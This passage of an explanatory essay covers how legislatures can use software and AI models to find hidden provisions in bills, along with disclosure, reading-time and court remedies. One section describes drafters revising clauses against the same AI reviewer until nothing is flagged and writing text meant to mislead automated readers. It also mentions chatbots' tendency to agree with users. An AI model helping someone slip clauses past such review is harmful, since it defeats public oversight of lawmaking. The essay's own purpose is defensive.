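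Nobody appears to have published a test of how often AI summaries omit hidden provisions, and the CRS trial didn't include one. Researchers could plant one clause in each of 50 bills, ask current chatbots for summaries of the usual length, and count how many describe what the clause does. Longer summaries would presumably mention more of the clauses, but with diminishing returns. Summarising a bill means selecting the details that seem important, and whoever hides a provision tries to make it look routine.

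## Running an AI-assisted review of a bill

A review for hidden provisions has to start from a complete list of the bill's changes, not a summary, and work out what each change does, however routine it looks. Several legislatures have tools for parts of this work, but none appears to do all of it regularly.

| Step | Who or what should do it |
|---|---|
| Fix the exact text | Ordinary software |
| Show the text as changes to current law | Ordinary software, with a person for the changes it can't apply |
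| List every altered definition, exception, date and cross-reference | Ordinary software, then a model for those without the usual wording |
| Ask who gains and who loses from each | A model to suggest, a simulator to calculate, a person to check |
| Compare the result with the sponsor's stated purpose | A model, then a person |
| Rank the flags and judge them | Lawyers and subject experts |
| Repeat after every amendment | Ordinary software to find what changed, then the same steps again |

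### From the exact text to a list of changes

A review is useful only if it covers the right version of the bill. Anyone who had checked only the corrected draft of Estonia's gambling tax amendment would have missed the extra word that later came back. The reviewer should save the file along with its hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. The reviewer may not be able to get the file before a vote, though. According to the Congressional Data Coalition's *Congressional Data Task Force Recap* (2026), the US Senate at times votes on bills that are not yet public.

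The next step is to show how the bill changes existing law, because instructions to strike and insert words are hard to understand on their own. Since 1929, the "Ramseyer Rule" has required US House committees to do this for the bills they approve. For a large bill, experts used to spend weeks applying thousands of amendments to hundreds of statutes. *Executing United States Bills into Law* (Mador-Haim and Hershowitz, 2023) describes how the House's Comparative Print Suite automates this work. The software finds phrases such as "is amended" and translates each instruction into a small formal language. It then fetches the relevant law from a database, makes the edit and saves the result. The translation follows grammar rules that people wrote, so it can't invent a change the way a chatbot can.

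Mador-Haim and Hershowitz ran the system on 194,151 amendments from bills in the 2021–22 Congress. It parsed the instruction in 94.5 percent of cases but completed the edit in only 69 percent. In about 12 percent, it couldn't find the law the bill cited, mostly because the database was incomplete. In another 11 percent, the law didn't contain the text the bill referred to, because of a data problem or a drafting error. The software reports these failures to users and warns them when a bill strikes a word that appears several times without specifying which occurrence.

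These warnings are good at catching typos and conflicting amendments. They are less useful against a hidden provision, because its author will try to write an instruction that works. The 31 percent of edits that the software didn't complete are a bigger concern. They are missing from the comparison, so a person has to apply them by hand before anyone relies on it. The rate may well have improved since, but there are no newer published figures.

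Access is also limited. The Office of the Clerk (2026) told the House Administration Committee in July that all House staff can compare two versions of a bill, but only those who have taken an online course can use the software to see how a bill would change current law. A little over 400 staff had that access, in addition to the House's drafting lawyers. In the Senate, about 70 staff from members', committee and leadership offices were using the software in a pilot.

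A chatbot is a poor tool for this step. Alexander Kolodin, an Arizona state representative, used ChatGPT to write the definition of a deepfake in a 2024 election law. He told Hersey (2024, *AI tools are being asked to draft laws*) that the chatbot was "not really great at handling strikeouts". Current models are surely better, but there is little reason to accept even a small risk of invented text when ordinary software can make the edit exactly.

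Once the changes are laid out, software can list the ones that deserve attention. It can search for words such as "means", "except" and "notwithstanding", for dates, quantities and section numbers, and for every other place in the law that uses an altered term. A model is useful for finding changes without these signals, such as a sentence under which a clinic "counts as" a hospital. The list should include everything at this stage, because reviewers miss things when they decide too early what looks harmless.

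Finding a provision is a separate task from judging it. The British government has an AI tool that finds reporting and consultation duties in the statute book. In a written answer, *Government Departments*, the attorney general explains that the tool does not indicate whether a duty is useful and that it was tested on a small data set (Hermer, 2026). A reviewer's list of a bill's provisions will have the same limitation, because it will not distinguish a start date chosen for a hidden purpose from hundreds of ordinary ones.

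New Zealand's drafting office used a similar division of labour in a prototype that compares an amendment bill with the act it changes and explains each clause in plain language. Ordinary code split up the documents, and the model only wrote the explanations. Apolitical's *New Zealand testing whether AI can draft plain-language summaries of new laws* reports that the explanations were far more accurate when the model worked on small sections instead of the whole bill. Bigger models generally wrote better drafts, but their mistakes were harder to catch. The trial ended without measuring error rates or time saved.

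The result about small sections creates a problem for reviewers, since a model given one clause at a time can't check it against a definition 300 pages away. To solve this, software can use the list to collect the definitions, exceptions and other provisions connected to each clause, and the model can read each small bundle.

### Who gains, who loses and what the sponsor said

For every change on the list, the reviewer asks who will pay, receive or have to do something different. A model can quickly generate possible answers. For the generator clause, these would probably include lost sales for manufacturers whose machines fall outside 480 to 500 kilowatts. But the model may lack data on how many manufacturers are inside the range, or its answer may include one that doesn't exist, so somebody has to check product lists or phone a hospital engineer.

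For taxes and benefits, a simulator can calculate a bill's effects. ModParl's *From Paris* describes LexImpact, a set of tools for French lawmakers. Members of parliament can use it to compare how current law, the government's proposal and their own amendments would affect fictional "test households" and the whole population. The calculation follows effects from one rule to another, so it can show that a higher social contribution lowers somebody's income tax. Another LexImpact simulator shows how a change in local government funding affects all 36,000 French municipalities, so a formula that favours one town should be easy to spot. But a simulator covers only the rules that someone has put into it, and these are unlikely to include a condition about kilowatts.

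Italy is testing a broader system called GENAI4LEX-B, a project led by the University of Bologna for the Chamber of Deputies. It combines a language model with legal rules translated into code. One component flags where a draft clashes with existing law, along with consequences the drafter might not have foreseen. According to Apolitical's *Italy's Chamber of Deputies testing generative AI to help draft legislation*, the prototypes are still in testing and nobody has measured their effect. The computers crashed often enough during tests that a team member had to watch them. Even a perfect clash detector would miss many hidden provisions, because a well-designed provision is consistent with existing law. The licence condition in the transport example leaves fewer firms to pay the levy without contradicting any existing law.

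The reviewer should record who gains and loses before showing the model the sponsor's explanation, because a model that reads the explanation first may simply repeat it. The reviewer should then check which effects the stated purpose explains. Keeping hospitals open during storms explains why the generator bill spends money and defines "hospital", but not why a 510-kilowatt machine is ineligible. There may be a good reason, such as a limit on fuel storage, and the sponsor should get the chance to give it.

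Legislators already use chatbots to review drafts, though usually their own. Kolodin submits a first draft and asks for counter-arguments and tighter wording before colleagues see it. Priestley, the Vermont representative, uploads bill language to have a chatbot review specific provisions, then shows the result to another person. She told McQue that chatbots' tendency to agree with users is a particular problem for legislators, who are often trying to build a case for something they want to pass.

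A sponsor's review of their own bill can catch errors and might catch a clause that a lobbyist slipped past them. It can't protect colleagues from a sponsor who knows what the clause does. At least one review therefore has to come from someone else, such as a non-partisan office, the opposition or a committee's own staff.

### Getting flags to people who can judge them

The reviewer should rank the flags before sending them to the experts, who may not have time to check them all. A flag should rank high if the clause moves a lot of money to few beneficiaries, if the sponsor's explanation leaves it out, or if the text was added after the last committee vote. Each flag should include the clause, the law it changes and a worked example of someone it affects. A lawyer could spend an afternoon on "This definition may raise concerns" but can confirm or reject "Car-only firms would stop paying a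 5 percent levy" in a few minutes.

Badly prepared flags can take more time than they save. Charlotin (2026), in *AI & Law Stuff*, quotes a news report that the European Parliament's legal service has at times been "tied up for days" investigating claims that members made with the help of AI.

A lawyer can check whether the model has read the law correctly, but a subject expert is often better at recognising an odd condition. Neither should decide whether a favour is acceptable. Mauro Zamboni, a legal scholar based in Sweden, separates gathering and comparing knowledge from legislative judgment, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026). Under that division, a model can help establish that only one company qualifies for the grants, and elected members decide whether to allow it.

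The review has to start again after every amendment. Software can find the altered words in seconds, along with the unaltered clauses that depend on them. When hundreds of amendments arrive together, it helps to group them. The Italian Senate uses an experimental system that finds similarly worded amendments almost instantly, and staff review and correct the groups (IPU, *How AI helps Italian Senate manage amendments*). A reviewer can read one amendment from a group in full and then check only how the others differ from it. *LLaMandement* (Gesnouin, Tannier and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that the French government trained to summarise amendments. Such summaries can help staff decide which expert should see an amendment, but like any summary, they can leave things out.

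### How many flags turn out to be real

Suppose a bill has 1,000 clauses, two of which are hidden provisions. An AI reviewer has a detection rate of 60 percent and a false alarm rate of 3 percent. These rates are invented. With n clauses, h hidden provisions, detection rate d and false alarm rate f, the expected number of flags is:

d × h + f × (n − h) = 0.6 × 2 + 0.03 × 998 = 1.2 + 29.9 = 31.1

Only about one in 26 flagged clauses is a hidden provision, but that is about 19 times the rate in the whole bill, which is one in 500. If a lawyer needs half an hour per clause, reading the 31 flagged clauses takes about 16 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000.

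Reducing false alarms helps the lawyer more than raising the detection rate does. A false alarm rate of 1 percent would cut the number of flags from 31 to 11, with the same 1.2 real ones among them. Raising the detection rate to 90 percent would find 0.6 more hidden provisions per bill, but the lawyer would still have about 31 flags to check.

An AI review would produce 30 flags even for a bill with nothing hidden in it, so the number of flags is almost no evidence about whether anyone hid something. A headline saying that AI found "30 suspicious clauses" in a rival's bill would therefore mean very little.

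Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, the NACP, shows that screening on this scale is practical, though its experts read whole documents, not single clauses. In the first quarter of 2025, it monitored 883 draft laws and government acts and picked 40 (4.5 percent) for detailed analysis, according to its *Reboot of customs and procurement of the Ministry of Defence* (2025). In October, it picked 15 of 465 (3.2 percent) and found 45 corruption risk factors in those 15, according to its *Anti-corruption expertise* (2025). These figures don't measure how many risky drafts the first reading missed.

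CHESNO, a Ukrainian watchdog, has also started using AI to look for harmful provisions in parliament's bills. Its *AI Against Corruption* says CHESNO's analysts have found several gaps in the rules on cleaning up industrial pollution, but gives no detection rate or false alarm rate.

### What a second reviewer adds

A legislature could run a second AI reviewer with the same detection and false alarm rates and send a clause to the lawyers if either reviewer flags it. If the two make mistakes independently, both will miss a hidden provision 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). The detection rate therefore rises to 84 percent, but the false alarm rate nearly doubles, to 5.9 percent. If the legislature instead requires both reviewers to flag a clause, the false alarm rate falls to 0.09 percent and the detection rate to 36 percent.

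In practice, two similar models will often miss the same clauses. Suppose that when one misses a hidden provision, the other also misses it 80 percent of the time, instead of the 40 percent we would expect if their errors were independent. Suppose also that when one raises a false alarm, the other raises the same one 60 percent of the time.

| Reviewers and rule | Flags | Real flags | Share of flags that are real | Chance of missing both hidden provisions |
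|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 31.1 | 1.20 | 3.9% | 16% |
| Two independent, either flags | 60.7 | 1.68 | 2.8% | 3% |
| Two independent, both agree | 1.6 | 0.72 | 44% | 41% |
| Two similar, either flags | 43.3 | 1.36 | 3.1% | 10% |
| Two similar, both agree | 19.0 | 1.04 | 5.5% | 23% |

The last row is the most likely to mislead people. A clause flagged by two independent reviewers has almost a 50 percent chance of being a hidden provision, but the chance is only about 5 percent when the reviewers are similar. A member who hears that "two AI systems flagged this" needs to know how similar the systems are.

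Models from different companies can give similar answers because they learn from much of the same text and often look up the same sources. Charlotin came across an example in a French dispute over whether the Council of State or the Constitutional Council may review a budget that the government adopts by ordinance. Most of the scholarly debate is behind paywalls, but one well-known jurist had argued for the Council of State in a freely available blog post. The models Charlotin asked tended to give that answer. Some noted that the question was open, but they too relied heavily on the post. In most attempts they also cited a second blog post that reaches the opposite conclusion, but gave it little weight. Asking another model would not have provided a fully independent second opinion, because much of its answer would have come from the same post.

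A reviewer that works differently is likely to be more independent than another chatbot. It could be a tax simulator, or a simple program that flags any changed definition that more than ten other provisions rely on. It could also be a person who knows the industry and hasn't seen the model's list.

### When the drafter has the same reviewer

The arithmetic so far applies only if the hidden provisions were written without the reviewer in mind. A drafter who can use the same reviewer can revise a clause until nothing is flagged, much as the lobbyist model did with its critic. If each new version had a 60 percent chance of being caught, the reviewer would have only an 8 percent chance of catching five in a row. That chance would be higher in reality for effects that are hard to disguise. A drafter can also write text that misleads an automated reader.

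One defence against retries is to keep secret which reviewer the legislature uses. This works less well the more similar the drafter's model is to the hidden one. On the invented rates above, a clause that has got past the drafter's model would get past a similar reviewer 80 percent of the time, but past an independent one only 40 percent of the time. However, there are only a few leading models, so a determined drafter can test against all of them. The secret is also hard to keep when the sponsor's staff may use the same tools, and members could reasonably object to an unnamed program holding up their bills. A legislature could publish the review procedure and its measured error rates, but keep the model and its instructions private until after the vote.

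Using several model families makes the drafter's job harder even without secrecy, since a clause has to get past all of them. It also produces more false alarms if a flag from any one model counts. The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI* describes a platform that will offer members models from several companies, which would make such comparisons easy. In the US, Wilson's *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* asked House appropriators for $650,000 so that eight support agencies, including the House's drafting lawyers, could each test at least two platforms. Wilson, who works for the non-profit POPVOX Foundation, mainly wanted to avoid dependence on one vendor, but the same tests would show which models make different mistakes.

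To measure that, a legislature needs to plant flaws, or "seeds", in copies of real bills. Airports do something similar when they show security staff fake weapons on X-ray screens. The seeds must stay out of the actual bill, since a forgotten one could become law. If one model misses 20 of 50 seeds and a second model misses 16 of the same 20, the two are close to useless as a check on each other. If the second misses only 8 of those 20, their mistakes look independent. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested to McQue that trained people and models should look for errors in the same draft bills to compare their results. Seeds would make that comparison much more informative, because the testers would know what there was to find.

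Fifty seeds give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If it finds 30 of them, its true rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 74 percent. Seeds also resemble the tricks testers have thought of, so a good score is weaker evidence that the reviewer would catch a trick nobody has tried.

Human sampling covers some of that gap. A lawyer reads a random selection of the clauses that no model flagged, and a drafter can't test a draft against that selection in advance. But sampling finds very little for the time it takes. In the 1,000-clause bill, the single reviewer leaves 969 clauses unflagged, which contain an average of 0.8 hidden provisions. Reading 50 of them at random would take 25 hours and find an average of 0.04 hidden provisions, or one provision for every 24 such bills. If both hidden provisions were among 100 clauses added after the last committee vote, sampling from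 those clauses would find ten times as many. Some of the sample should still come from the rest of the bill, or drafters would know to insert their clauses before that vote.

Seeded tests seem the best of these defences to start with, because without them a legislature can't tell whether the others work. Adding undisclosed reviewers and several model families is worthwhile where it takes little extra money or effort. Random sampling makes sense mainly for long bills on subjects where a single clause could be worth a great deal.

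### Whether cheap review helps more than cheap drafting

AI makes it easier to write a hidden provision and to search for one. It does much less to reduce the work of checking a flagged provision, because an expert still has to work out whether the model is right. That gives people who hide provisions an advantage even if reviewing software improves as fast as drafting software.

Suppose AI drafting triples the amount of text to 3,000 clauses, with six hidden provisions. The software now produces about 93 flags, 3.6 of them real. If the lawyers still have only 16 hours, they can check a third of the flags and will find an average of 1.2 hidden provisions. The legislature's detection rate therefore falls from 60 percent to 20, even though the software's is still 60 percent. The lawyers may have less than 16 hours if they also have to repair AI-drafted text. Good ranking would reduce the drop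 by putting more of the real flags in the third that the lawyers check.

Legislatures also tend to get new tools late. Wilson says the House often takes more than a year to authorise a technology, whereas a lobbyist can subscribe to a new model on the day it comes out. Models improve quickly, so the model a legislature uses for review may be much weaker than the one that wrote the clause.

The defenders' main advantage is their number. Someone hiding a clause has to get it past everyone who might look, and once a bill is public that includes rival companies, campaign groups and journalists, all of whom can afford a chatbot. No single reviewer needs to check every clause the AI flags. A competing generator manufacturer would care about one clause and would know immediately what the kilowatt range meant. With AI review, groups that could never have paid a lawyer to read a whole omnibus bill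 can do the kind of search that exposed the tobacco credit.

AI therefore probably helps people checking a bill more when the text has been public for several days, and helps people hiding something in it more when the text appears the night before a vote. A model can read a long bill overnight, but lawyers can't check 31 flags by morning, and rivals may not know there is anything to look for. Outsiders also have to work out how a bill would change existing law, because the House's comparative prints are not open to the public. The Congressional Data Coalition has asked for them to be made public.

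## Disclosure, reading time and repair after enactment

Rivals and campaign groups can search a bill for hidden provisions only if its final text is public for a few days before the vote. Many legislatures have rules meant to guarantee that time. Other rules limit what a bill may contain, or make it easier to find out who requested each provision. Leaders tend to set these rules aside when they are in a hurry, which is also when hidden provisions are hardest to catch.

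### The 72-hour rule

The US House normally can't take up a bill until its text has been public for 72 hours. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Legislative Measures in the House of Representatives (The "72-Hour Rule")* (2025), if a committee has approved the bill, the 72 hours start when a draft of the committee's report becomes available. For other bills, they start when the text becomes available, and the bill later introduced must match that text exactly. The rule also covers conference reports, the final compromises between the House and the Senate.

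A simple majority can get around the 72-hour rule in a single day. The House usually debates a bill under a "special rule", a resolution from the Rules Committee that sets the terms of debate and can waive the 72 hours. The House normally has to wait one legislative day before it considers a special rule, so it first adopts another special rule that removes that wait. It can then adopt the special rule for the bill and pass the bill a few hours later.

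Even the one-day wait can be very short, because a legislative day ends whenever the House adjourns. On 23 June 2016, the Rules Committee presented a special rule at 1:23 a.m. The House adjourned at 1:34, met again at 2:30 and took up the rule at 2:33, 70 minutes after the committee presented it.

Another exception is less visible and more useful to someone hiding a clause. A special rule can be "self-executing", meaning that when the House adopts the rule, it also adopts an amendment to the bill without a separate vote. The Rules Committee stated in 2021 that such changes do not affect the 72-hour period. A kilowatt range can therefore be added to a bill on the fourth day, after the bill has been public for three.

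The current Republican leaders have promised not to take up a "major amendment" of this kind until the third calendar day it is available. The day of posting counts, so one posted on Monday night can be taken up on Wednesday morning. The promise is not a House rule, and a kilowatt range would hardly count as major.

Weekends have counted towards the 72 hours since 2019. If leaders post a bill at six on Friday evening, the House can vote at six on Monday evening, after one working day. In the invented example of a 1,000-clause bill, checking the AI reviewer's flags took a lawyer 16 hours, so two lawyers would need all of Monday.

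There is little direct evidence on how well reading time works. GPO's *Deschler-Brown Precedents, Volume 16, Chapters 32* records that the House often waived a 1970 rule requiring a three-day wait for conference reports. Opponents found the tobacco credit within days, so a wait before the vote might have stopped it. But Estonia's parliament had two weeks between the second reading and the final vote on its gambling tax, and still passed the extra word. Reading time helps only if somebody uses it to check the text, and cheap AI review makes that more likely. A wait that restarts after every change to the text would probably do more against hidden provisions than any other rule on how a bill passes. It would also delay urgent bills, so leaders would want exceptions to it too.

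### One subject per bill

Most US state constitutions limit a bill to a single subject, and many require its title to state that subject. If a legislature adds a gambling clause to a bill on school buses, a court can strike down the clause or sometimes the whole law. The US Constitution has no such rule, so Congress can pass omnibus bills.

Drafters can get around a single-subject rule by choosing a broad subject, such as "taxation" or "public health", and courts often accept this. The rule also works only if somebody notices an unrelated clause and sues. Its main weakness against hidden provisions is that most of them fit the bill's subject. For example, a generator's rated output belongs in a bill on generator grants, and a credit against a tobacco tax belongs in a tax bill.

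The rule does help indirectly. If a bill deals only with hospitals, a person who knows hospitals can read all of it, and nobody can redefine "hospital" in a bill about farm programmes. It is unclear how much this helps in practice, because the states with such a rule also had thousands of copied model bills.

France restricts amendments instead. According to a parliamentary memorandum published by Dalloz Actualité, an amendment at first reading needs at least an indirect link to the bill. The National Assembly checks for this link when an amendment is filed, including when the government files it. At later stages, a stricter "funnel" rule generally limits new amendments to the parts of the bill on which the two chambers still disagree. The funnel rule is more useful against hidden provisions because it limits late additions, whatever their subject. But a drafter can still add a condition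 to a clause that the chambers have not yet agreed on.

### Named sponsors and outside authors

Reviewers can question a named sponsor, but nobody admitted to writing the tobacco credit. Legislatures usually put a member's name on each amendment, but party leaders or a committee chair can combine dozens of requests in one package under a single name. Requiring a name beside each item would give reviewers someone to question about it, though that member might only have passed on somebody else's text.

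Six French deputies tried to deal with that problem in July 2026. Their *Amendement N° CL75* (Pochon, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2026) would have required an amendment's explanatory statement to say if a lobbyist had supplied the amendment. The deputies disclosed that their proposal came out of discussions with the campaign group Transparency International France. They said a working group on procedure had unanimously supported the idea, but the National Assembly's law committee rejected it.

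The rejection may have had little to do with the idea itself. According to the committee's record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 84* (2026), Pierre Cazeneuve, the member in charge of the reform, said at the start that he would oppose most changes in order to protect a deal between the party groups. The National Rally, the largest opposition party, also promised to vote against amendments that upset the deal.

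Language models would make such a rule easier to evade. The French proposal covered amendments that a lobbyist had "transmitted". If a lobbyist only suggested a prompt and an aide's chatbot wrote the clause, the aide could truthfully say that no lobbyist had supplied the text. A disclosure rule would have to cover whoever asked for a clause as well as whoever worded it.

Drafting files can reveal such requests if they are public, because they contain the emails and notes that pass between a legislator's office, outsiders and the lawyers who draft the bill. More than half of US states kept these files confidential when the Center for Public Integrity checked for its investigation of model bills. Illinois keeps the identity of whoever requested a bill secret even after a member introduces it.

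Wisconsin makes its bill drafting files public, and they can show who asked for a provision when the bill's text doesn't. In 2015, the proposed state budget would have removed a reference to improving people's lives beyond the classroom from the University of Wisconsin System's mission statement. Governor Scott Walker claimed that the changes were a mistake, but the drafting file showed that his aides had asked for them. In 2014, another file showed that business groups had helped draft a bill making it harder to sue asbestos manufacturers.

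These two cases are the best available evidence that a disclosure rule can expose intent. They don't show how often it does, and people who know that a file will be public may make requests by phone instead. But requests to a chatbot are normally written. It is unsettled whether the public can see them. Washington's legislature is redrafting its AI policy, and McNally reports that a key question is whether staff prompts to tools such as ChatGPT are public records. If they are, they could show who asked for a clause and why, as Wisconsin's files do.

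### Maggy Krell's amendment in California

Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce an amendment to the state constitution on 7 December 2026 that would prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making when the legislature makes laws. "AI is not the 4th branch of government," she told NPR (*A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write*, 2026). The amendment would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers and then voter approval.

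The proposal is narrower than that headline. The amendment would still let legislators use AI for research and to compile, compare and summarise laws, and it would not ban AI outright from drafting. But it would invalidate a law if AI had replaced human decision-making in creating it. Krell did not explain who would determine this, or how.

That gap is serious because invalidation is a severe penalty. Any company that disliked a law would have a reason to claim that a chatbot had made the decisions in it, and software that detects AI text is too unreliable to prove or disprove the claim. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, warned that a law against using AI has to specify exactly what it forbids and whom it applies to. Such precision is difficult here because a legislator who accepts a chatbot's draft after one quick reading has arguably made a decision, and so have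 the members who vote for it.

The amendment would also miss most hidden provisions. If a lobbyist tells a model to limit the grants to machines between 480 and 500 kilowatts, a person has made the decision and the model has only written it down. The amendment comes closer to covering a case where an aide asks for a neutral grant programme, the model chooses the range by itself and nobody notices. Even then, a court would have to decide whether the members' votes counted as human decision-making.

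Calo thinks that legislators who rely on AI may never learn to write laws. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, worries that they will stop questioning the text and in effect leave the decisions to the tool. Both effects would help someone hide a clause, because a person who has never drafted a definition is less likely to notice a strange one. But Coglianese also pointed out that people have their own biases and limitations, and that AI might reduce mistakes and prejudice in lawmaking. Lobbyists already write bills that legislators adopt with few changes, so banning AI would not return the drafting to elected members.

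### Other rules on AI in legislatures

Few legislatures have binding rules on AI. In the Inter-Parliamentary Union's (IPU) 2024 survey, 7 percent of parliaments had comprehensive legislation and internal regulations on using it, and 14 percent had internal procedures, according to Bar-Siman-Tov. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy published 40 voluntary guidelines for parliaments in July 2024. The IPU (2024) published its own voluntary guidelines that December, recommending small pilot projects and strong human oversight. The IPU's *Risks and challenges for parliaments* advises parliaments to set rules for disclosing AI use in the legislative process, to make AI systems auditable, and to be "extremely cautious" about putting AI into core legislative systems.

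Italy's Chamber of Deputies may be the closest to requiring disclosure of AI use. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Human oversight and content creators always remaining responsible for content* describes draft guidelines that went to a committee on 30 July 2026, with final adoption planned for September. Members would have to disclose AI use that significantly affected material intended for people outside the chamber. It is unclear whether such material includes the text of an amendment.

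The European Union's AI Act has imposed some labelling duties since August 2026, but these are unlikely to apply to many bills. The duty for text covers material published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and exempts text that has undergone human review or editorial control. An aide who read an amendment drafted by a chatbot before filing it could probably claim the exemption.

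Other proposals are stricter about speeches than about legislation. *Compulsory artificial narrative disclosure for official rhetoric (CANDOR) act* (Chan, 2026), a New York bill, would require state legislators to announce what percentage of their floor remarks AI had written and declare that the words were "not the product of my own organic intellect". It doesn't require them to say anything about AI in the text they are voting on. The Irish Times' *Fianna Fáil MEP proposes AI guidelines restricting use in speeches and policy* (2026) reports on an AI-assisted draft policy by Barry Andrews, an Irish member of the European Parliament. The policy's restricted uses include drafting speeches and deciding how to vote, but it lets AI assist with amendments. It therefore does little about provisions hidden in amendments, though it makes sense if the aim is to keep politicians sounding like themselves.

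### Would a label reveal the purpose?

Members rarely volunteer that they have used AI. They disclosed AI use in none of the texts that Suvanto and colleagues' detector flagged. Those texts included around 300 Swedish motions in the latest parliamentary year, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* (2026), and 243 UK texts since 2022, according to Holyrood. No binding rule required disclosure for most of that time, so the result doesn't show how many members would break such a rule.

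Some lawmakers would find it hard to comply with a disclosure rule. *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern* (Hult, 2026) includes an interview with Scott Odenbach, a South Dakota representative who has asked Grok for first drafts of bills but couldn't recall which ones. The rule would therefore need staff to record AI use as they work.

Suppose everyone disclosed their use of AI, and AI helped to write 400 clauses of the 1,000-clause bill with two hidden provisions. If people who hide provisions use AI as often as everyone else, those 400 clauses will contain an average of 0.8 hidden provisions, or one in 500. That is the same rate as in the whole bill, so the label doesn't help a reviewer find them. If people who hide provisions use AI twice as often as everyone else, the rate is one in 250. The AI reviewer in the earlier example, which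 used invented error rates, did far better, since one in 26 of the clauses it flagged was a hidden provision.

An honest label also doesn't explain what a clause does. John Hughes, another South Dakota representative, told a tax committee that Grok had helped rework his bill on a new class of taxable property and he was "astounded" by the result. The committee learned from this which tool had worked on the text, but not who would pay more tax. A record of who used which model could still help investigators if one vendor's drafts turned out to be slanted.

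A disclosure rule would expose a hidden purpose only if it covered the purpose of each clause. It could require the sponsor to state who requested the clause, what it is for and which companies the sponsor expects to benefit. A dishonest sponsor could lie, but colleagues would then have a statement they could try to disprove and could hold the sponsor to later. If an honest sponsor couldn't answer, the clause would need checking.

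### Repealing a clause after it becomes law

The simplest remedy for a bad clause is another law. Estonia's parliament passed its repair bill in less than four weeks, and Congress repealed the tobacco credit within months. But almost everyone in Estonia agreed that the extra word was a mistake, and the tobacco credit was large enough to cause public anger. A clause worth $200,000 a year to one company is unlikely to make the news, and the company has reason to lobby against repeal. The repair also needs time in a crowded legislative schedule.

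Legislatures sometimes collect small repairs in a "technical corrections" bill. These bills are useful, but a new provision is easy to hide in one because members expect only fixes to typing errors and broken cross-references.

A sunset clause makes a provision expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The beneficiary then needs a vote to keep the money coming, instead of critics needing one to stop it. If the clause worth $200,000 a year expires after five years, the company gets $1 million rather than an open-ended income. The protection disappears if the legislature renews a hundred expiring provisions together without reading them, or if the drafter puts the important definition in a permanent part of the law. Sunsets can also harm legitimate programmes, since a hospital may not want to plan around a grant that could expire.

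A review clause requires somebody to report on how the law has worked. Unlike those who review a bill before the vote, these reviewers can look at actual payments. After two years of generator grants, a list of suppliers would show that every machine came from one company, without anyone having to interpret the statute. But this works only if the reviewers check who received the money. If they report only how many hospitals now have backup power, they could call the programme a success and never mention the kilowatt range.

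### What courts can fix

A court can act only if someone with the right to sue brings a case. A rival generator manufacturer might have that right, but ordinary taxpayers usually can't sue in US federal courts merely because the government has spent money badly.

Judges differ in how closely they follow a law's wording. Textualists read the words as a reasonable reader would have when the law passed, and are reluctant to depart from that meaning because of what legislators wanted. Purposivists ask what problem the legislature was trying to solve, and prefer a reading that helps solve it.

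The US Supreme Court divided along roughly these lines in its 2015 case on the Affordable Care Act. The Act gave tax credits to people who bought insurance on an exchange "established by the State", but in many states the federal government ran the exchange. Six justices held that the credits were available there too, because the rest of the Act made little sense without them. The three dissenters thought the words plainly excluded the federal exchanges.

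Both kinds of judge will correct an obvious drafting slip, which American lawyers call a scrivener's error. In 1993, the US Supreme Court disregarded misplaced quotation marks that would have accidentally repealed a banking provision. The House of Lords set the British test in *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* in 2000. Before correcting a provision, a court must be "abundantly sure" what its purpose was, that the drafter and Parliament failed by accident to give effect to that purpose, and what, in substance, Parliament would have enacted without the mistake.

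The table gives a rough idea of how courts using these approaches might treat three clauses.

| Clause | Following the text | Following the purpose | Correcting an obvious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's extra word | Online roulette is untaxed | Online roulette is probably taxed | Possible, because the clauses for later years show the intended wording |
| The licence condition in the transport act | Car firms pay no levy | Uncertain | Unlikely, because the sentence makes sense as written |
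| The 480 to 500 kilowatt range | Only those machines qualify | Probably the same | No, because nothing shows what range the legislature would have chosen |

The licence condition is the hardest to predict. The bill's summary called it a clarification, and a purposivist judge might reason that a clarification shouldn't cut a levy's revenue by 40 percent, so the drafter's reassuring label could count against the car firms. But judges are generally reluctant to impose a tax on people the law's wording doesn't cover, so the firms would still have a good chance of winning.

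A well-written hidden provision should survive all of these approaches. A textualist will apply the kilowatt range because it is clear. A purposivist has no strong reason to ignore it, because it fits a programme for hospital generators and a sponsor can defend it by citing fuel storage. It contains no visible mistake for a court to correct. Arguing that the range unfairly favours one company would probably fail too, because US courts usually uphold an economic rule under the federal constitution if they can think of any legitimate reason for it.

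Proof of a corrupt motive may not help either. In 1795, Georgia's legislature sold a vast area of land cheaply to companies that had bribed many of its members. The next legislature repealed the sale. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), a dispute between two private buyers, the Supreme Court refused to examine the legislators' motives. It held that the repeal could not take the land from people who had since bought it in good faith.
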